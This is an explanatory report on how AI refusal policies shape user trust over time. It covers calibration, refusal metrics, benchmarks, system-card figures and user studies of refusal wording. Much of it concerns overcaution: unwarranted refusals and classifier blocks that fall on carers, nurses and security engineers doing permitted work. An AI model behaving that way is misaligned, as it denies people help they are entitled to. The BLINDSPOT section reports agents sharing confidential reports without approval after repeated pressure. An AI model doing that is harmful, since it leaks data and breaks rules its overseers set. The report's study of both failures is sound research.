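# Judging AI refusal policies by their long-run effect on human trust

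## Refusals, trust and acceptability: the ideas needed

AI assistants and robots refuse some requests. A chatbot will not explain how to make a nerve agent, and a household robot may refuse to carry hot oil past a child. Developers want such refusals to prevent harm, and they usually test them one at a time, marking each response right or wrong. But people who use a system every day encounter refusals repeatedly, remember them and change what they ask. Some researchers have therefore begun to study how refusals affect people's trust over longer periods, and whether people accept them.

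In an invented case, a woman looks after her father at home and uses a chatbot most days. Early in the month, she asks how much paracetamol he can safely take with a cold remedy that also contains it. The chatbot declines and tells her to see a pharmacist. The next morning she asks about reading medicine labels and gets a full and correct answer. A week later, after three bad nights, she asks how many of her own sleeping tablets she could crush into his tea, and the chatbot declines. In the third week she asks whether a herbal supplement interferes with his blood thinner, and the chatbot says it is unable to answer. Near the end of the month, her father takes his evening pills twice. The chatbot would have told her who to ring, but she doesn't ask because her experience has led her to expect that it won't answer questions about medicines.

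A tester who scored the month's four responses would mark the first as a mistake and the other three as correct, assuming the chatbot really had no reliable answer about the supplement. Such a score is a single-episode metric, meaning it is based on one response or one short task and leaves out what the person does or thinks later. It doesn't reflect that she learned to get round a refusal by rewording, or what happened on the twenty-sixth, when there was no response to score. Whether these things count depends on the horizon, the span over which the evaluator counts effects, which may be a turn, a conversation, or weeks and months.

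A little evidence suggests that people expect the effect of a refusal to change over time. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who use language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals. They read cases of refusal and rated the psychological effect from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The average was 3.49 for the first minutes and hours, which is slightly harmful, and 4.07 for the days, weeks or months afterwards, which is about neutral. These ratings are forecasts, because nobody followed the people in the cases to see what happened to them. The researchers also drew the cases from news stories and Reddit threads where complaints predominate.

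### The parts of a refusal policy

A refusal policy is the rule that determines which requests a system declines and how it declines them. A developer can write the rule down, or the system can acquire it through training on many examples and ratings. If the rule comes from training, people can learn what it is only by watching what the system does.

The most visible part of a refusal policy is its coverage, meaning which requests the system refuses. A refusal is unwarranted if the system could have met the request safely, and a policy that often leads to unwarranted refusals over-refuses. The opposite error is unsafe compliance, where the system carries out a request it should have refused.

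The frequency of refusals depends as much on who is asking as on coverage. Under the same rule, a student practising French verbs may never see a refusal, while a nurse with questions about overdoses may see several a day. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats frequency as a separate variable. Its 599 participants each judged 18 responses from a system that never, seldom or often refused. The study varied frequency because one refusal may come across as caution, but a string of them as incompetence.

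Refusals also differ in wording. An explained refusal gives its reason, and a constructive refusal offers a safe alternative. Partial compliance gives general information that nobody could act on, without saying that anything is missing. It is debatable whether partial compliance counts as refusal. Tang and colleagues define refusal as any case in which a model fails, openly or not, to engage with a request in the way the context led the user to expect, including replies that steer to another topic. This definition captures users' experience, but it also depends on their expectations. The same reply can therefore be a refusal to one reader and a decent answer to another, which makes refusals hard to count in a log.

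Consistency is the part most easily overlooked, because it shows only across several requests. The chatbot refused the paracetamol question one day and answered it the next, when it was worded differently. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with autopilots, plant controllers and similar machines, reports that a small fault with unpredictable results affected trust more than a large fault of constant size. Operators could even come to trust a faulty controller if the fault was systematic and they could find a way to manage it. Those machines made errors rather than refusing requests, so applying the finding to chatbots is an inference, but it seems a fair one. Users who know that a chatbot never discusses doses can plan around that, which they can't do if it answers only about a third of the time.

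### Harmful requests and unknown answers

The chatbot declined to help with the sleeping tablets because answering might lead to harm, so this was a harm-based refusal. It declined the question about the supplement because it had no reliable answer. This is a knowledge-based refusal, which technical papers often call abstention.

Developers want knowledge-based refusals because language models produce plausible but false statements, known as hallucinations, and a model that declines when it is unsure will produce fewer of them. Over-refusal is a risk here too. Nahar and colleagues cite a benchmark on which one of Meta's models, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, had the lowest hallucination rate among the answers it attempted but wrongly declined 56.77% of the answerable questions.

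Knowledge-based and harm-based refusals can have identical wording. "I am unable to answer that question", a refusal from Nahar and colleagues' experiment, could be either. But a person can reasonably draw different conclusions from each kind. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) separates performance trust, which is about whether a system works reliably, from moral trust, which is about whether it is ethical and sincere. A knowledge-based refusal bears mainly on performance trust, because it discloses a limit of the system. A harm-based refusal also bears on moral trust, and it can imply suspicion of the person who asked.

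This matters for reading the later evidence, much of which concerns knowledge-based refusals. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, every explanation cited either insufficient or conflicting information, and none described a request as dangerous. Such findings probably also apply to harm-based refusals where both kinds share a cause, such as frustration at not getting an answer. They provide no evidence about how it feels to be suspected.

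### Trust, trustworthiness and calibration

In one of the most cited definitions of trust in machines, Lee and See describe it as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They distinguish trust from reliance, which is behaviour. Beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but not have time to switch it on.

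Trustworthiness is a system's quality of deserving trust. Writers often blur trust and trustworthiness, and *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) criticizes the use of a single word for both the psychological process by which trust forms and the normative question of whether a system merits it. Everett and colleagues also distinguish actual trustworthiness from perceived trustworthiness. Engineers can make a system safer, but people still form their impression of it from the cues they happen to see, and a refusal is one of the more conspicuous cues.

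Some philosophers object that nobody can trust a machine. They think trust requires a partner capable of good will or of honouring commitments, and that people only rely on software, as they might rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues reply that people treat AI systems as things they can trust, whether or not the philosophers are right. They cite a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and odd to say "I trust the moon". Research on how people react to AI can therefore study trust without settling the philosophical question.

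How people respond to a refusal also depends on what their trust is based on. Lee and See name three bases: performance (what the machine does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Trust based on several of these tends to be sturdier than trust based on only one, which can be volatile. A refusal without an explanation gives the user only bad news about performance. An explanation can add information about process or purpose, which is the best theoretical reason to expect explanations to help. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) takes this concern further, arguing that if nobody understands a system, people will either accept it blindly or reject it outright, even if it is perfectly safe.

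Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is. Trust above that level is overtrust. Lee and See called trust below it distrust; recent authors prefer undertrust, a word that, according to *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), draws attention to the opportunities an overcautious user misses. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed that tracks calibration while a person uses an AI system, reduces the idea to a subtraction:

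Δ = H − M

Let H be an estimate of a person's trust in a system at a given moment, M an estimate of the system's trustworthiness then, and Δ = H − M. The threshold τ is the largest mismatch that is tolerable, and it should be smaller for riskier uses. Trust is well calibrated if Δ lies between −τ and τ. The person overtrusts the system if Δ is above τ and undertrusts it if Δ is below −τ. For example, if both estimates are on a scale from 0 to 1 and τ is 0.1, a user whose trust is 0.8 overtrusts a system whose trustworthiness is 0.6, because Δ is 0.2.

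The subtraction is simple, but M is hard to determine, especially for refusals. A chatbot might be right in 95% of the medical answers it gives while refusing a third of the medical questions it could have answered. The carer needs to know both that its answers are good and that it often refuses without good reason, and a single M cannot express both. *Unpacking the dynamics of generative AI use in our daily lives* (Araujo, 2026) lists the assessment of actual trustworthiness among five obstacles to understanding calibration in everyday use. The others are the complexity of private use, uncertainty about who or what the person is trusting, uncertainty about what kind of thing a conversational agent is, and the way calibration happens over time with a technology that adapts to its user. At least two of these bear directly on refusals, because the user may blame the model, the company or the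 law when a chatbot declines, and a later version may not decline.

Calibration also involves more than the overall level of trust. Lee and See use "resolution" for how sharply trust responds to differences in capability, and "specificity" for how far it is tied to a particular function or moment. The carer's trust has some functional specificity, since she gave up on the chatbot for medicines but went on using it for other things. But her category is too broad, because the chatbot would have handled the double dose well. Her trust also has little temporal specificity, because she had stopped asking about medicines and would not find out if the developer repaired the policy on the twentieth. Lee and See suspect a similar loop in older automation, where people don't use a system they distrust and so come to trust and use it even less.

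### Why more trust is not always better

The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake by rejecting automated controllers, which undermined the machines' potential benefits. Lee and See open their review with both cases and advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". Everett and colleagues likewise warn researchers against assuming that more trust is better, and cite studies that found people overtrusted AI when making risky financial decisions and when distinguishing enemy combatants from civilians.

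A drop in trust after a change of refusal policy can therefore be a good thing. Suppose a chatbot gets one in five drug-interaction questions wrong and its users act on nearly every answer. The developer makes it decline such questions, and users come to trust it less about medicines. A trust questionnaire will record a loss, although the users are safer. Conversely, a chatbot that complies with every request may gain trust it does not deserve.

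The same level of trust may be worth more in some users than in others. *Calibrated trust as the value condition for patient facing generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a conceptual framework for health care, predicts that users with high trust and low literacy will rely on AI unsafely, while those with moderate trust and high literacy will check it habitually and get the greatest net benefit. No data yet support these predictions, but they are still a reason to distrust any evaluation that reports only an average trust score.

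### Three ways of measuring trust

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people. Questionnaires range from a single item ("Do you trust ChatGPT?") to long scales, and *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) offers a validated one for generative AI. Many scales combine different aspects of trust. Everett and colleagues note that a widely used one counts "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" toward the same score, so a harm-based refusal that made a system look less capable but more principled could leave the total unchanged.

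When people are asked also matters. Augenstein (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, reports an experiment with 5,151 people in which showing a chatbot's confidence and sources influenced first impressions of its answers, but the influence disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. A questionnaire given only before that feedback would have missed this change.

Researchers can also observe whether people rely on an answer, check it, come back or leave. Chatbot logs make it easy to measure re-engagement, which is whether the user sends another message after a response. Behaviour is harder to fake than an opinion, but it has causes other than trust. A person may send another message because the refusal made them angry, or come back the next day because their employer pays for no other assistant. Augenstein's interviews and survey found that people verify answers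 selectively, depending on the context, so a check may reflect distrust of the system or just a high-stakes question.

The third approach measures how well people's reliance on the system tracks its accuracy. The evaluator needs to know which answers were right, and then works out how often people relied on right answers and how often on wrong ones. The gap between those two rates shows how well people tell them apart. For refusals, the evaluator checks whether people accept the warranted ones and challenge the unwarranted ones, or reword every refused request.

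The three measures can give conflicting results. Suppose the carer rates her trust at 3 out of 7 on the questionnaire. Over the month she receives 40 answers she could act on, 30 right and 10 wrong, and she acts on 27 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. Her rating suggests undertrust, but the log shows heavy reliance, since she acts on 35 of the 40 answers. The comparison with accuracy shows that she acts on 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, so she hardly distinguishes between them. Neither of the other measures would reveal this problem.

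Real studies show a similar pattern. Everett and colleagues describe evidence that people call AI an untrustworthy source of moral advice but still change their judgements to match its advice, even when it gives no good reasons. Moral advice has no accuracy rate, so the quality of the reasons has to stand in for one, but the three readings still diverge. Stated trust was low, reliance was high, and reliance depended little on whether the advice deserved it. Lee and See's review includes an older result in the opposite direction, in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of the automation's failures in one experimental condition, compared with 18.7% for low scorers.

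### Acceptability

Acceptability is whether people regard a refusal, or a policy of refusing, as legitimate and tolerable, even if they dislike it. It differs from trust, because a person can trust a system and still object to its refusals, or distrust it and think a particular refusal right. The carer might have resented the answer about the sleeping tablets that night, agreed with it by morning, and kept using the chatbot for shopping lists throughout. Her satisfaction would have fallen while her acceptance held, and retention, which measures only whether she kept using the product, would not have changed. Someone else might think the same refusal proper and still move to a rival that answers faster.

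Satisfaction is the measure most likely to mislead when used in place of the others. Nahar and colleagues found that participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with hallucinations and least satisfied with refusals, even though they rated the hallucinations as less accurate than the correct answers. Tuning a refusal policy to satisfaction ratings would therefore reward confident false answers over honest refusals. To learn about acceptability, researchers have to ask a different question, such as whether the system should give the same reply to anyone who makes that request.

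It also matters whom the researcher asks. In Tang and colleagues' survey, professionals rated refusals as slightly more helpful than users did (4.07 against 3.64), but ratings varied widely in both groups and the samples were too small to draw much from the difference. Users also have their own interests. Everett and colleagues cite findings that people place more trust in self-driving cars that protect passengers than in those that protect pedestrians, and that they are slower to see an AI's unfair decision as unjust when they gain from it. Users may likewise find unsafe compliance acceptable when the risk falls on somebody else. In the sleeping tablets example, the carer's father had more at stake in the answer than she did, but a survey of the chatbot's users would not include him.

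## What single-episode safety tests measure and miss

Most published figures on refusals come from tests that involve no users. A tester collects requests, labels each one harmful or benign, sends it to the model in a fresh conversation and records whether the model refused. Each reply counts as a warranted refusal, an unsafe compliance, an unwarranted refusal or a proper answer, and the standard scores count these four outcomes in different ways.

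### The standard scores

Testers most often report two rates:

unsafe compliance rate = harmful requests the model carried out ÷ all harmful requests

unwarranted refusal rate = benign requests the model refused ÷ all benign requests

Technical papers usually call the unwarranted refusal rate the over-refusal rate. A tester needs both this rate and the unsafe compliance rate, because a chatbot can get a perfect 0% for unsafe compliance by refusing everything, or for unwarranted refusal by refusing nothing.

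Some researchers treat refusal as a classification task, like spam filtering, and borrow its scores. If the aim is to detect requests that deserve a refusal, the scores are:

precision = warranted refusals ÷ all refusals

recall = warranted refusals ÷ all harmful requests

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Recall is 1 minus the unsafe compliance rate, and F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 500 harmful and 500 benign requests, and the chatbot refuses 475 of the harmful ones and 5 of the benign ones. Its unsafe compliance rate is 5% and its unwarranted refusal rate is 1%. Its precision is 99% (475/480), its recall is 95%, and its F1 is 97%.

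Precision depends on the mix of requests as well as on the chatbot. Suppose the same chatbot goes into use and only one request in a thousand is harmful. Out of 100,000 requests, it refuses 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 benign ones. Precision falls to 95/1,094, or about 9%, so roughly ten out of eleven refusals are unwarranted. Precision in real use would probably be higher, because testers choose benign requests that look dangerous and most ordinary requests don't look dangerous. Even so, a precision or F1 score from a balanced test is a poor guide to how often refusals in real use are warranted.

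Other papers count compliance as the positive result, which changes the meaning of all three scores. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) does this in tests of small open models trained on different styles of refusal. After training on refusals with a stock opening ("Sorry, but I can't help with that") followed by a reason, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 40% of safe requests that looked harmful. This is a recall of 0.40, which with a precision of 0.94 gives an F1 of 0.56. Training on the reason without the stock opening raised recall to 0.65 and F1 to 0.77. Precision also rose slightly, to 0.95, because the additional answers to safe requests outweighed the additional answers to harmful ones. But compliance with one of the two sets of harmful requests rose from 2% to 6%, an increase that matters when choosing a refusal policy and that only the separate rates show.

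All these scores also depend on how the tester recognises a refusal. The simplest method, which *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) uses, compares the opening of a reply with a list of stock refusals and ignores the rest. Another method, which takes more computation, is to have a second language model judge the whole reply. Jordan (2026) compared the two methods in the measurement appendix of *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. Phrase matching gave OpenAI's GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while judge models put it at 20.9%, because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. Phrase matching undercounted refusals by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, giving 7.0% against the judges' 11.5%, because that model refuses in a more conversational style.

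Partial compliance is even harder to score. Kim and Kim gave their judge model instructions for handling replies that look like answers but omit information or hedge too much, and its verdicts agreed well with human raters' verdicts. Without such instructions, a tester could count the same replies as successes.

### XSTest, OR-Bench and current scores

Early safety-trained chatbots often refused requests because of a single alarming word. Röttger and colleagues introduced XSTest in 2023 to measure this. Its 250 safe prompts superficially resemble harmful ones, just as a question about blowing up a balloon resembles one about blowing up a house. Cui and colleagues introduced the much larger OR-Bench in 2024, and testers often use its hardest subset, OR-Bench-Hard, which has 1,319 prompts. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes its grading, in which a model labels each reply a direct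 answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and both kinds of refusal count towards the refusal rate.

XSTest now hardly distinguishes between leading models. Jordan tested six models on XSTest and FalseReject, a newer set of benign prompts designed to be difficult. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model refused. Jordan counted a reply as a refusal only if two judge models agreed.

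| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 |

A model's unwarranted refusal rate means little without the name of the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro refuses 0.4% of prompts on XSTest and about 20% on OR-Bench-Hard.

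*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no relationship across 21 models between the rate of unwarranted refusals and the rate of compliance with harmful requests (a correlation of −0.032). Unwarranted refusal rates on OR-Bench ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, and several models kept unsafe compliance near zero. But a comparison between models doesn't show what happens when a developer makes one model stricter or looser. *RISA* (2026), which describes a system that inspects a model's replies and can change them, found that moving the system's refusal threshold to get slightly fewer unwarranted refusals also weakened protection against harmful requests. The two results are compatible because better training can reduce both kinds of error, while moving a threshold reduces one and increases the other.

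Developers publish their own refusal rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports how often the model refused benign requests on sensitive subjects in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Fable 5.1 refused none of them through the API, the interface that programmers use, and 0.34% on claude.ai, the consumer site. Opus 5 refused 0.09% through the API and 0.47% on claude.ai.

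The two settings differ because claude.ai adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes safety rules. With those instructions, Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 99.53% of harmful requests, up from 94.67%, but the instructions also led it to refuse about one benign sensitive request in 300. That looks like a good tradeoff, though an average over all requests doesn't show whose benign requests were refused.

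OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at responding safely to unsafe requests and at avoiding refusals of harmless ones. But each developer chooses its own prompts and grading rules, so comparing companies requires a shared test. Jordan's results come from such a test of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, although Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer ones.

### Which part of the system refused

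Anthropic reports a 0.09% refusal rate for Opus 5 through the API, but 23.6% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts in Jordan's tests ended in a refusal. Jordan's prompts were harder, and they also had to pass through the additional safeguards used in production, which Anthropic left out of its measurement.

A request can fail at three points in such a system. An input classifier, a separate program that screens for dangerous subjects, may stop the request before the model finishes replying. The model may refuse, or an output filter may withhold a finished reply. On OR-Bench-Hard, the classifier stopped 17.4% of the requests to Opus 5 and the model refused another 6.2%, so the classifier accounted for 73.7% of the refusals.

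Opus 5 had 794 classifier blocks and 790 written refusals across all 7,664 prompts in Jordan's collection, which included harmful ones. Of those blocks, 517 were on prompts labeled benign. Classifier blocks were much rarer for the other models, with 146 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 38 and 19 for the two Gemini models, and none for Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5 mini. Output filters acted only four times in the whole exercise.

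Leaving out a layer of safeguards can also make a system look less safe than it is. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful prompts, Opus 5 itself refused 80.8% of requests, compared with 97.8% for Haiku 4.5. But the classifier blocked another 16.3% of the requests to Opus 5, so 97.1% were either refused or blocked.

The kind of refusal users get depends on whether it comes from the model or a classifier. A model can give its reasons, suggest an alternative and take account of what the person said earlier. Jordan found that only the model's own refusals could respond to the conversation. This may change, since OpenAI also combines model refusals with classifiers and reports work on helping its safeguards handle context across conversations.

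Anthropic's Fable models complicate the count further, because an older model answers when a classifier blocks a request. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how independent testers scored these answers. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back on the older model in roughly 8% of tasks in its main index, and it included those answers in the score. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure. Neither scoring method is obviously wrong, because the user does get an answer, but it may be worse than the one they paid for.

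Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reported that these safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Without them, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of benign requests through the API. Nearly all the unwarranted refusals users met may therefore have come from these safeguards, which the system card's headline figure excludes.

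That layer has since become less strict. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, including about 60% fewer for cybersecurity and about 40% fewer for biology. If the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, as Anthropic believes, most of the blocks that disappeared were unwarranted.

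People can also disagree about which refusals are "unwarranted". Anthropic defines a classifier's false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", and it deliberately blocks some benign or borderline work as a safety margin. A security engineer doing legitimate work may run into such a block. Anthropic would say the classifier worked as designed, but the engineer was refused something the system could have done safely.

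### Where single-episode tests work well

Some harms can be judged from a single response. If a chatbot gives one person working instructions for a nerve agent, it has failed, regardless of how user trust changes later. Such failures are also rare, so a tester needs many attempts to find them. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a failure that happens once in 1,000 harmful requests, a tester needs about 3,000 such requests. Software can easily send that many. Jordan put the whole collection to six models, producing nearly 46,000 conversations. Few studies with human participants could approach that number, and it would be irresponsible to have volunteers seek dangerous help in earnest.

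Testers can also repeat the same requests on every new version to see what has changed. Anthropic did this when the share of harmless replies to harmful requests fell from 96.34% for Opus 5 to 94.67% for Fable 5.1. It traced most of the difference to questions about illegal drugs, where the model would decline the explicit request and then give practical details meant to reduce harm. Anthropic deliberately grades these replies strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use. A doctor who treats addiction might have graded some of them differently, but a developer can at least find the replies and judge them for itself.

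### Longer conversations with simulated users

To check for inconsistency, Jordan took benign prompts that a model had refused and sent each one four more times. Most drew refusals again, but 10.1% of the prompts for Opus 5, 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol also drew an answer. These shares are rough because they depend heavily on how the tester handles replies that the judges disagree on. Under the most permissive rule, every model's share is between 21.8% and 34.5%. By any of these counts, some users who ask the same harmless question twice will get one refusal and one answer.

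Behaviour can also deteriorate within a conversation. In tests on suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 99.30% of single requests that might indicate risk. In longer conversations with a simulated user, Anthropic judged its behaviour appropriate throughout in only 60% of conversations through the API (±14 points) and 94% on claude.ai. The conversation scores are lower partly because one lapse fails a whole conversation. A model that handles each turn properly 95% of the time will get through ten turns without a lapse only about 60% of the time.

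*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this problem. It tests agents, which are models that act through tools, for example by sending files or changing records. It includes 35 scenarios, mostly set in workplaces, and over 2,500 conversations averaging 14.7 turns. Another language model plays the user, who either has a legitimate task or wants something the rules prohibit. The scoring covers what the agent did as well as what it said, so an agent that announces a refusal and then sends the file fails.

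The researchers ran the same set-ups with different turn limits. The table shows how often four of the thirteen models carried out a prohibited action, as a percentage of the conversations in which the simulated user sought one.

| Model | 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns | Full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 11 | 17 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 24 | 33 | 41 |
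| Mistral Large 3 | 18 | 35 | 47 | 58 |

A one-turn test would have ranked these four models correctly but understated the failures of the weaker three by a factor of three or four. Some of the increase over more turns comes from having more chances to fail. When Asif and colleagues ran each set-up ten times instead of once, the share of set-ups in which GPT-4o failed at least once rose from 23% to 51%. The simulated user's reactions also mattered. GPT-4o failed in 11% of conversations when the simulated user couldn't see the model's previous reply and in 22% when it could.

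GPT-4o later carried out 27% of the prohibited requests it had at first refused, compared with 5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If real users had the same experience, they might well learn to keep trying after a refusal, which would weaken the policy even where refusing is right.

To catch agents that achieve safety by refusing too much, the test pairs prohibited requests with "safe twins", matched scenarios in which the same kind of action is allowed. In one pair, a finance analyst asks the agent to find and summarise a confidential report, then share it. In the prohibited version, the recipient is outside the company and nobody has approved the transfer, so the agent should refuse. In the safe twin, the recipient is an authorised colleague, so the agent should send the report. An agent that refuses both is reacting to the word "confidential" instead of applying the rule about who may receive the report.

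Claude Opus 4.6 carried out 4% of prohibited requests and 74% of their safe counterparts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out 12% and 90%. Which is better depends on how much harm a leaked report does compared with blocked work. Asif and colleagues offer a single score, the square root of the product of the benign completion rate and one minus the unsafe completion rate, but its formula weighs the two rates the same way regardless of those harms. On the main benchmark, Opus 4.6 completed 72% of benign tasks and 4% of prohibited ones, for a score of 83.1. An agent that completed 96% of the benign tasks and 28% of the prohibited ones would get the same score.

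The results are preliminary, and not all of them are consistent. Each conversation should have only one outcome, but the figures show Llama-3.3-70B completing 98% of the safe twins and wrongly refusing 9%, a total of 107%. Failures increase with length in all thirteen models, so that finding is more secure.

BLINDSPOT tests the model over a longer horizon but doesn't measure how people respond. The simulated user doesn't lose confidence in the agent, complain to a manager or decide to send the next report by hand. The safe twins show how often an agent blocks legitimate work, but not what an analyst would do after being blocked a third time.

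### From refused requests to refused people

A rate per request can be converted into a rough forecast for a user. Let p be the unwarranted refusal rate and n the number of benign requests a person makes. If each request has the same independent chance of refusal, then:

chance of at least one unwarranted refusal = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model unwarrantedly refuses 0.5% of requests, a user who makes 200 requests has a 1 − (1 − 0.005)^200, or about 63%, chance of at least one unwarranted refusal. A rate that looks negligible on a test therefore means that most regular users will eventually get one.

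An unwarranted refusal rate of 0.5% may be spread very unevenly across users. If 1,000 users send 200 requests each, they get about 1,000 unwarranted refusals, an average of one per person. If these fall at random, about 630 people get at least one, and hardly anyone gets more than four. If they all fall on 5% of users, each of those 50 people has about 20 requests refused, a tenth of all they send, and the other 950 people have none refused.

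Real refusals cluster on people who work with sensitive subjects, like the nurse in the earlier example. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, refused benign biology research prompts in 91.7% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41.7%. These percentages are imprecise because the benign set contained only 12 prompts, with five trials each. But Vals AI also reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

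Interpreting a published refusal rate requires knowing which requests it covers and whether it counts requests or sessions. The 0.34% rate for Fable 5.1 on claude.ai applies to benign requests on sensitive subjects. Someone who makes 200 such requests a month has a 49% chance of at least one unwarranted refusal that month. If only 20 of the 200 are on sensitive subjects and the rest carry no risk of refusal, the chance is under 7%. If blocks fall independently, blocks in 5% of sessions mean that about 0.5% of requests are blocked when each session has ten requests, and about 0.1% when each has fifty.

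The formula also assumes that people keep asking the same kinds of questions. The carer in the earlier example stopped asking her chatbot about medicines after several refusals. If the 50 most affected users also stopped asking about the subjects on which it refused them, the unwarranted refusal rate in the chatbot's traffic would fall to zero without any change in its policy, and the developer might mistake this for an improvement.

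## How people rate a single refusal

A refusal rate doesn't measure how people react to refusals, so researchers ask people to rate a refusal or choose the better of two replies. These studies consistently find that people dislike refusals, and bare refusals most of all. Their findings differ more on what works best instead. Most of the studies ask about one reply at a time, so, like safety tests, they don't measure longer-term effects.

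### Votes between two answers

The largest set of judgements of single refusals comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, read replies from two language models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these contests, each involving a single request. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest. The classifier matched the hand labels on 88% of a held-out sample. It separates ethical refusals from technical ones, such as when the model has no access to live prices. These two categories correspond roughly to harm-based and knowledge-based refusals. The classifier also identifies disclaimers, where the model states a reservation but attempts the task.

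| Type of reply | Contests won (%) | Won against an ordinary answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36 | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38 | 27 |
| Technical disclaimer | 30 | 25 |
| Technical refusal | 16 | 13 |
| Ethical refusal | 8 | 4 |

The 38% win rate for ethical disclaimers is probably due in part to contests in which the rival model refused outright. Against ordinary answers, responses with these disclaimers still won 27% of the time, compared with 4% for ethical refusals. Voters seem to tolerate a model stating its ethical concerns if it then helps.

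Voters were slightly more likely to prefer a refusal when the request was clearly dubious. Refusals won 11% of contests over requests that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as harmful, and 7% over requests it didn't flag. The tool didn't flag 70% of the requests that were refused on ethical grounds, many of which were jokes or questions about cheating in video games. Longer ethical refusals also won more often, perhaps because they included reasons and alternatives, but Pasch measured only their length and their similarity to the request.

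The voting format probably exaggerates how much people dislike refusals. Voters usually see the refusal beside an answer to the same request, while ordinary chatbot users see only the refusal. Votes also record preference, which is closer to satisfaction than to acceptability.

### Five ways to respond

In an experiment, researchers can keep the request the same and vary the wording of the refusal. Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, ran two studies, one on refusals caused by technical limits and one on refusals caused by policy. Participants found brief refusals without a reason the most frustrating and the least useful, and they generally appreciated refusals that diverted them to something else.

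In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) added partial compliance to the comparison and varied why the person was asking. They wrote neutral questions and gave each one a benign and a malicious motive. For example, a participant might ask how to make fire without matches in order to camp or to burn evidence after a crime. Each of the 480 participants, all in the United States, put eight questions to chatbots and rated the prepared replies on 7-point scales, for a total of 3,840 rated responses.

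For half the participants, the chatbots fully answered the benign requests and refused or only partly answered the malicious ones. The other half got the reverse. Each participant received four full answers and one example each of a flat refusal, an explained refusal, a constructive refusal and partial compliance. The table gives average ratings calculated from the study's regression results, assuming the two halves were equal in size.

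| Response | Satisfaction: benign / malicious | Ethical appropriateness: benign / malicious | Transparency: benign / malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.7 / 5.4 | 6.1 / 5.8 | 5.4 / 5.3 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 / 4.1 | 5.5 / 5.2 | 4.5 / 4.3 |
| Explained refusal | 2.5 / 3.1 | 4.2 / 4.8 | 3.9 / 4.6 |
| Constructive refusal | 2.7 / 2.9 | 4.1 / 4.4 | 3.5 / 3.7 |
| Flat refusal | 1.7 / 2.4 | 3.1 / 4.1 | 2.4 / 3.0 |

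Partial compliance ranked second to full compliance on almost every measure. Averaged over both motives, it lowered satisfaction by 1.41 points relative to a full answer, while a flat refusal lowered it by 3.45. Explanations helped less than partial compliance. Nahar and colleagues also found that giving a reason raised participants' satisfaction with infrequent refusals only from 1.23 to 1.91.

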